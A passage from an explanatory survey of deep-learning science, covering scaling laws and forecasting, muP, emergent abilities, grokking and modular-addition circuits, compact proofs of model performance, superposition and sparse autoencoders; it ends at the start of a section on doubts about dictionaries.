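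$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For Chinchilla, the re-fitted constants give 0.028 on both sides. The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla should have had fewer parameters and much more text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula put the best size at 40 billion parameters, but their two other methods gave 67 and 63 billion, and they built a model with 70 billion.

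The mistake came partly from rounding and partly from their fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of summing them and so stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The fault in the program also led them to report an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best model size to the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. A separate extraction of the data, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), gave a range more than forty times wider and centred on 0.50, which supports the main finding that model size and data should grow together.

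A scaling law can predict a network's total error well while getting the parts of that error wrong. Similarly, an explanation of a network can reproduce its outputs without matching the steps the network takes to compute them.

Correct software doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure had missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two fits certified to be within 1% of the best still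 differed 75-fold.

### How far the forecasts have reached

Some forecasts have been much more accurate than that range suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. The team used the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is computation, and measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate. OpenAI didn't publish the constants or the amount of computation, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

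Other predictions can be checked. In *Predict before you train* (2026), particle physicists fitted the Hoffmann formula to small models of collision data and then trained five larger ones, with up to 113 times the computation. The largest prediction error was 0.66%. Held and the Marin Community, an open research project, released 88 language models called Delphi that all follow one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of using 81 of them to forecast the error of the seven largest, across a 333-fold gap in computation. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average. A method that fitted the Hoffmann formula and then used a second neural network to predict how far off the formula would be was off by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest model. The Hoffmann formula alone was off by 0.149, which is large because a difference of 0.04 can correspond to a threefold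 difference in computation.

The formula's shape is part of the problem. It adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, but *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives evidence that the two interact. With almost no training data, the formula gives an almost infinite loss, although a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. The formula also has no term for overfitting, in which a large model trained repeatedly on the same small dataset gets worse on new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement with an upper limit on loss and an overfitting term, and the replacement extrapolated better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

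Good forecasts also depend on how the models are trained, and they apply only to models trained in similar ways. OpenAI wrote that it had developed its training methods specifically to behave predictably across model sizes, and the Delphi models share a training recipe for a similar reason.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Engineers must also choose the learning rate before training. They can try dozens of values on a small model, but they can usually afford to train the largest model only once, and with the standard setup the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

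Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. If a neuron has $n$ inputs of about 1 in size and the weight changes all push its total in the same direction, the total changes by about $n\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, that is 1 for a neuron with 1,000 inputs and 10 for a neuron with 10,000, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is much too large for the wide one.

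The maximal update parametrization (muP, or µP) corrects for this. It divides the learning rate of such weights by the width and rescales the starting weights and the output to match. A training step then changes each neuron's activation by about the same amount at any width, and the best base learning rate stays nearly the same. Greg Yang and colleagues, in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and all the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

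Yang and a colleague derived muP's scaling factors from theory, by working out what happens in a network of infinite width, rather than by fitting a curve, as with the Hoffmann formula. Engineers still have to find the base value by experiment, and Simon and colleagues say the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use in practice.

### What the loss leaves out

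A model could learn arithmetic, or some rare and dangerous behaviour, without a visible change in the loss curve. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving a thousand possible answers equal probability to predicting the right one with certainty. The loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.00007, which is far smaller than the error of any forecast described above.

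OpenAI had mixed results when it tried to forecast abilities directly. It predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems quite well from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Some abilities remained hard to predict, and OpenAI gave the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The model reads about someone who takes a bet and must judge whether the decision was right given the odds, ignoring how the bet turned out. For example, someone who risks $900 at terrible odds to win $5 has made a bad decision even if they win. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so extending the trend would have meant predicting a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

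Researchers disagree about how common such surprises are. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. Accuracy on simple arithmetic, for instance, stayed near zero across a wide range of GPT-3 model sizes and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

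Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score answers. If an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts, the score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. By choosing similar rules, they produced "emergent" abilities in image networks.

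They were probably right about many of the graphs. But Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on several of these tasks improved before the scores did. The all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters for many purposes, since a bank can't use a sum that is right in only nine digits out of ten. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if researchers pick it before training the large model and know what value of it corresponds to success. Hindsight neglect is harder to attribute to the choice of score, because performance on it fell before it rose.

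Later work has tried to make that conversion explicit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests a two-step method on the Delphi models, using a set of school mathematics problems. The first step extrapolates how well a larger model will predict the text of a worked solution, and the second uses an S-shaped curve to convert this into the share of problems solved. The second step worked well. The first became inaccurate when the researchers fitted it only to the smaller models and forecast for much larger ones, which made the final prediction inaccurate too. The loss on one narrow kind of text seems to be harder to extrapolate than the loss on text in general. The loss on the worked solutions also followed a less regular curve in models that had been trained further after the first stage, as nearly all commercial chatbots have been.

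Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that success rates in such training also follow S-shaped curves. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip) and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. Such predictions are useful for deciding whether to continue an expensive run. However, this one covered only a doubling of the computation, compared with a factor of ten thousand for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. It also predicted success only on problems like those in training, so a designer would learn little from it about other behaviour.

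### Learning mechanics

Nobody can yet calculate the exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, from a network's design. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to anticipate them using theoretical results for simple two-layer networks, which suggested 0.5 for size, and results on gradient methods, which suggested at most 0.5 for data. Both measured values were lower than 0.5.

Simon and colleagues, the optimists from the first section, want a theory that could calculate such numbers. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how training changes a network's weights, as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They argue that this theory has begun to appear, citing five lines of research.

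Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One such family is deep linear networks, which omit the nonlinear function in each neuron. The smallest is the two-weight network $f(x) = w_1w_2x$. Larger ones learn the strongest pattern in their data first, then the next strongest, often in sudden steps whose timing theorists can calculate.

Researchers can also simplify a network by treating it as infinitely wide. Depending on how its output is scaled, such a network either learns features or learns the task while barely changing inside. muP grew out of this work. Simon and colleagues count the study of training settings as evidence in its own right.

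Scaling laws are simple rules that researchers found by experiment. Another such rule concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. The one-weight network from before has a loss of $(2w-6)^2$, whose curvature is 8. Gradient descent is stable only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.05$ the limit is 40, and the weight settles at 3. At $\eta = 0.3$ the limit is 6.7, and the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.9, and keeps moving further from 3. In large networks, if each step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there while the loss keeps falling. An engineer can therefore predict the trained network's sharpness from $\eta$, without extrapolating from smaller models.

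Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, which suggests that many design details don't affect the result. The internal representations of language and image models also seem to grow more similar as the models improve, although this depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Most of these results concern averages. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and they expect the theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks.

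They also answer several objections. One is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. They reply that modern networks have only recently provided much to explain, and that experiments are inexpensive. Older theories did mislead people. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that classical statistics predicts a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its data and do badly on new examples. In practice, the error does rise as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, but then it falls again, and very large networks work well.

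Another objection is that theorists understand only toy models, while the systems people care about are huge. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but point out that muP and scaling laws are already useful without one. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think humans will stay involved, and add that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand themselves.

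One reply to the objection that a model's high-level behaviour matters more than its equations is to compare the study of neural networks to other sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality the psychology. Each would need the others. For example, learning mechanics can't account for meaning, because nobody can write an equation for what makes a picture show a dog.

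A theory of training could test what interpretability researchers usually assume: that features are directions, that a computation happens in an identifiable part of the network, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. Researchers might use the theory to derive the conditions under which each assumption holds, and so learn where their methods will fail. The theory could also explain why a particular mechanism forms during training, and interpretability gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain. So far this is mostly a plan, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among their open problems.

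The hardest objection to answer is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both, and admit that it lacks a theory of data. Researchers know some regularities, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages, but they have no general description of the structure in natural text that a network learns from. Most suspect that this structure largely determines the exponents in scaling laws.

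Eric Michaud, one of Simon's co-authors, and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network acquires many separate skills, each quite suddenly, starting with those that reduce the loss most. If the usefulness of these skills follows a power law, the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. Both sides of the dispute about emergence could then be partly right. To predict when a model will learn to add three-digit numbers, its designers would need a list of skills ranked by how much each helps predict the training text, and nobody has one.

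## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm was reverse-engineered

Researchers can study how networks learn to add by training one only on addition. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A modulus of 113 gives only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one.

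In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. The network had one layer, 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

The network memorized the training questions within about 1,400 passes through the training data, but it did badly on the test questions. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the test questions suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Memorizing the 3,800 training answers would not help with the other 8,900 questions, so the network must have learned a general method by then.

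### Adding by rotation

The method places numbers on a circle. With modulus 5, the numbers 0 to 4 sit 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. To add 3 and 4, the network has to add these angles. Its first set of weights, the embedding, turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle rather than the angle itself. These are the coordinates of the number's point on the circle. For 3 they are −0.81 and −0.59, and for 4 they are 0.31 and −0.95.

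The next step combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 3 + 4, the results are −0.81 and 0.59, the coordinates of the point at 144°. That point represents 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. Adding the angles gives the remainder because 216° + 288° is one full turn plus 144°.

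Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score wins, so the network answers 2.

With modulus 113, a single circle separates the answers poorly. The numbers can go round the circle $k$ times, where $k$ is called the frequency. At $k = 14$, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer, but at $k = 35$ it scores −0.990. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles. An answer that is too high by 16 scores well on both circles, but a third circle lowers its total. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

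The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a value computed from $a$ by one computed from $b$. Attention can do this because it scales the information from each token by an amount that depends on the tokens. The network had four attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. Two of them computed these products, and the other two mostly amplified the signals. The neurons did the rest of the combining.

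### Evidence for the algorithm

Any pattern across 113 numbers is a constant plus a sum of waves with 56 possible frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding had sizeable waves at only six frequencies, and that the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of waves at these five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

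Regular patterns could still be a by-product of some other method, so the team also removed frequencies and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five raised it considerably. Deleting everything the neurons sent to the output at all five frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. When they instead deleted all the other frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%, so the network did the task slightly better with only the five frequencies in the explanation. A formula with five fitted coefficients also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores.

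This is unusually good evidence because the explanation covers the whole task and gives numerical predictions about the intermediate steps and the effects of interventions.

### Progress before the jump

Once the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it throughout the training run. They tracked restricted loss, which is the network's loss when only the five final frequencies are kept, and excluded loss, which is its loss on the training questions when those five are removed.

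For the first 1,400 passes the network memorized answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary test loss stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, because the network was relying more and more on circles to answer questions it had already memorized. Weight decay probably caused this shift. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which favours methods that need smaller weights. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the circles. Test accuracy jumped during this period, although the general method had largely formed before the jump.

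Someone watching these measures would have had thousands of passes' warning of the jump, but only if they already knew which frequencies to track. The original measures use frequencies that the team identified in the finished network. To avoid this problem, the team suggests calculating the excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest. The measures also don't show when the jump will come. Unlike Fermi, Nanda and colleagues had no known threshold to watch for. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five finished memorizing at around pass 1,400, but the jump came at different times, and the networks used different sets of three to five frequencies.

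The jump also depends on the set-up. These networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar form of regularization, and with enough training data there was no delay between learning the training questions and learning the rest. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking became weaker as networks were trained to add more numbers, up to five.

### The clock and the pizza

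Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so a designer who has read about this network can't assume the next one will work the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had constant attention, so it always weighted the two numbers equally. Both arranged the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy. The first used Nanda's method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The second learned a different method because it couldn't use attention to multiply.

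They call the second method the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which requires only averaging. With modulus 5, these are the midpoints for three sums whose remainder is 2:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° and 72° | 72° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0° and 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 | 216° and 288° | 252° | 0.81 |

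All three lie on one line through the centre, since 72° and 252° are opposite directions. Each remainder has its own such line. To find the answer, the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on, treating opposite directions as the same. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute because $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

The scores come out as

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

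The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The correct answer to 0 + 2 therefore scores only 0.31, compared with 1 on the clock. If two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the method becomes unreliable. One circle of the pizza network got only 32.8% of the sums right by itself. The complete network got them all right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

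This weakness made it possible to tell the methods apart. For each of the network's main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75%. Accuracy could not have distinguished them, because both methods can produce the same correct answers.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to normal and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock. The switch came closer to normal attention in wider networks, so adding neurons alone could change the algorithm. Many networks used neither method. Across the range of settings, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had properly circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze. The original explanation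 was correct for the network it described, but it no longer held after a small change in the design.

### Deriving the waves from theory

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) addresses whether the waves could have been predicted before training. It derives them for a simpler network, using a quantity called the margin. For one question, the margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The network's margin is the smallest margin across all questions. Multiplying all the weights by ten would increase the network's margin without improving its answers, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size.

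An earlier theorem shows that if training includes a very small penalty on large weights, the network with the lowest possible penalized loss has close to the largest possible margin. Mathematicians can then look for the weights that maximize the margin without training a network.

The network in the proof has one layer of neurons, each of which squares its total. A neuron with weight $u_a$ for the first number, $v_b$ for the second and $w_c$ for the answer contributes $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the score of $c$. The square contains the product $2u_av_b$, so these neurons can multiply. Morwani and colleagues show that a neuron's average contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers is proportional to

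$$\sum_{j\neq 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u(j)$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in the weights $u$, and likewise for $v$ and $w$. The sum multiplies three strengths together, while the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each product shrinks to 35% of its former value, and the two together make only 71%. The best neuron therefore puts everything into one frequency.

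The largest margin also requires every frequency to appear somewhere in the network. In the example with modulus 5, adding the second frequency's scores to the first's gives a total of 2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each of the four wrong ones, so all the wrong answers score equally far below the correct one.

When the team trained networks that met the proof's conditions, each neuron had almost exactly one frequency and every frequency was present, as the theorem describes. With ordinary neurons and a more common weight penalty, about 90% of a typical neuron's strength was in one frequency. For this kind of network, a designer can therefore calculate the form of the weights, the full set of frequencies and the size of the margin from the design.

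But the theorem doesn't determine which neuron takes which frequency, just as theory didn't determine the individual weights in the two-weight network. It also assumes that training covers all the questions and finds the best possible weights, so it can't predict grokking, which involves questions the network hasn't seen. The theorem doesn't fit the transformer that started this research, which used five of 56 frequencies. Morwani and colleagues proved it after Nanda's team found the waves, so it explained a known result, although someone could in principle have proved it first.

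*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to fill some of these gaps by following a two-layer network through training. It attributes the final frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies structure present by chance in the random starting weights. If this is correct, much of what looks arbitrary in the finished network depends on the starting weights, which a designer can read before training. The paper largely agrees with Nanda's account of grokking. It describes memorization followed by two stages of generalization, driven by the competition between reducing the loss and weight decay.

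### One algorithm or several

Much of this work was motivated by the hope of universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on related tasks learn similar solutions. If it holds, researchers won't have to start again with every new network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's explanation from modular addition to other mathematical groups, such as the reorderings of a list. Another team then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. This finding and the pizza algorithm made universality look doubtful.

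McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. There are 13 numbers with the first remainder and 7 with the second, but only 10 has both. Each frequency in a neural network narrows down the answer in a similar way. Frequency 14 in Nanda's network gives high scores to the correct answer and to numbers about 8 or 16 away from it. Frequency 35 gives high scores to a different group, and the correct answer is in every group. The groups are only approximate, because 113 is prime and can't be divided evenly.

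This description leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses $m$ random frequencies with modulus $n$, then with probability at least $\rho$ the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the highest possible score, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With a probability of 90% and a lead of 10%, six frequencies are enough for modulus 113, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in the trained networks did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. The exception is a one-layer network with no trainable embedding, which learns all the frequencies, as Morwani's theorem requires. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number.

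Other work has found similar structure. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time, and Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes circles in the part of a language model that adds. But researchers still disagree about details. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* says neurons in the first layer add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted them with products of waves.

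Whether there is one algorithm or several depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken's account covers more networks, including ones with up to four layers, and gives a designer something to predict. But it leaves out the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers, which someone would need to know to predict where a damaged pizza network will fail.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

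If several explanations fit the same network, researchers need a way to compare them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using each explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make most of the checking unnecessary, which shortens the proof, and should give a bound close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

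Gross and colleagues studied a task even simpler than modular addition, in which the network outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers without neurons, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and needs no explanation of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's output is a sum of separate parts and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position. For example, checking simpler inputs that contain only 50, 30 and 7, or only 50, 30 and 12, is enough to show that the network handles 7, 50, 12, 30 correctly. The shortest proofs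 also use the finding that the network's attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, yet it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by only less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation another sixteenfold lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

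The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible, whereas ordinary ablation replaces it with zero or an average and measures the result. Attention in these networks follows size very closely, with the main pattern about 600 times stronger than the next, but the remainder isn't zero. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks where the main pattern was more dominant, so the score seems to measure faithfulness.

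Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to the pizza network and found a gap in the earlier explanations. Nanda's and Zhong's teams had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but had checked the step between by trying every input. In terms of proof length, they had explained nothing about that step. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons perform numerical integration, in which one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is

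$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

(Here $k$ already includes the factor $2\pi/59$.) The right-hand side is the clock's score again. This requires the neurons' input angles $\phi$ to be spread fairly evenly around the circle and each output angle to be twice the input angle. Both conditions held closely in the trained network, and the team confirmed the account on another 150 transformers.

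This explanation let Yip and colleagues put an upper limit on the neuron layer's error for all inputs without running the network on each one, using computation that grows only with the number of weights. They counted any limit below 100% as meaningful, which is a modest standard. They also explained why the pizza networks' scores looked more like the clock's than they should have. The networks used extra waves at twice each main frequency to compensate where the two numbers are nearly opposite.

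The results are discouraging for anyone hoping to prove things about large models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible four-token prompts, so only the shortest kinds of proof would be practical, and those gave the weakest guarantees. Guarantees also get weaker as networks get deeper, because errors can compound. If the unexplained part of each step could increase an error by 10%, three steps could increase it by 33%, but a hundred steps could multiply it by nearly 14,000. Even in their one-layer network, Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In practice such errors mostly cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why.

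One proposal is to settle for arguments about typical cases instead of proofs about the worst case. This would make the method easier to extend but give up the protection against rare inputs, which is the main reason to want a proof. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do, such as "give the largest number", and nobody has written an equivalent for "don't deceive the user".

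The Alignment Forum post *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* describes it as surprising that it took so long to find out how a simple one-layer network does modular addition, given how many people had studied the problem for 18 months. The trained network didn't even use superposition, which researchers often regard as the main obstacle to understanding larger models.

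## The cat-and-car neuron: what a single part of a network stands for

Superposition became the usual explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual example of such a neuron came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Its designers chose the layers, the number of neurons in each, and the training data, a public collection of photographs already sorted into 1,000 categories. They didn't choose what any neuron in the middle of the network would detect.

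To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly collect the photographs that activate it most, or start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron becomes very active. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used both methods on InceptionV1. Many neurons responded to one recognizable thing, such as curves, wheels or dog heads. But neuron 55 in layer 4e, written 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic. Someone who sees only that 4e:55 is active can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

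They also described a car detector whose signal, one layer later, was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They suggested that this saves space. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same spot, so they can share neurons without much confusion.

### Two features on one number

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks so small that the team could choose the features themselves. Each network received a list of features $x$, squeezed it into a shorter list $h$, and had to rebuild the original:

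$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

In the smallest case, two features, cat and car, share one number. Their weights are 1 and −1, and $b$ is zero, so the network stores the cat value minus the car value. It treats a positive result as a cat and a negative one as a car.

| Cat | Car | Stored number | Rebuilt cat | Rebuilt car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
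| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when the cat and the car are both present. Suppose each feature appears independently with probability $p$, at a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. Sharing the neuron then gives an average squared error of $p^2/3$. If the network stored the cat perfectly and always output the average value for the car, the error would be $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. If each feature appears 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error about a hundredfold.

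The trained networks behaved similarly. When features were common, a network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it kept more features than it had numbers to store them in, often in regular shapes, such as five features at the corners of a pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 introduction for lay readers, gives an example in which five concepts share two neurons this way, and a network given "dog" and "heart" together might mistake them for "apple".

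These experiments showed that training can produce superposition, and that how rare the features are helps determine when it does. They didn't show that superposition made 4e:55 respond to both cats and cars. In a real network, nobody starts with a list of the features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, single neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers first have to recover the directions that correspond to features. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

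$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how much of $x$ the sum fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries in use. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two terms. They also fix the length of every $d_i$, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths tiny.

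Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the dictionary has an entry for each neuron alone and a third, (0.71, 0.71), for the two together. Using the first two entries takes a total strength of 2, while using only the third takes 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the third entry. That is right if the pair stands for one thing. But the penalty favours the combined entry even if the network stores "red" and "car" separately and the training pictures happened to contain a lot of red cars. The dictionary therefore depends on the penalty as well as the network.

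In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The largest had a dictionary of 34 million features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature described earlier, which responded to the bridge's name in several languages and photographs of it. Others responded to errors in computer code, flattery, or descriptions of deception. Amplifying these also changed the model's answers in the expected direction. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of what the model represents doesn't explain all its computation or, by itself, make the model safer, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026).

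### Doubts about the dictionaries

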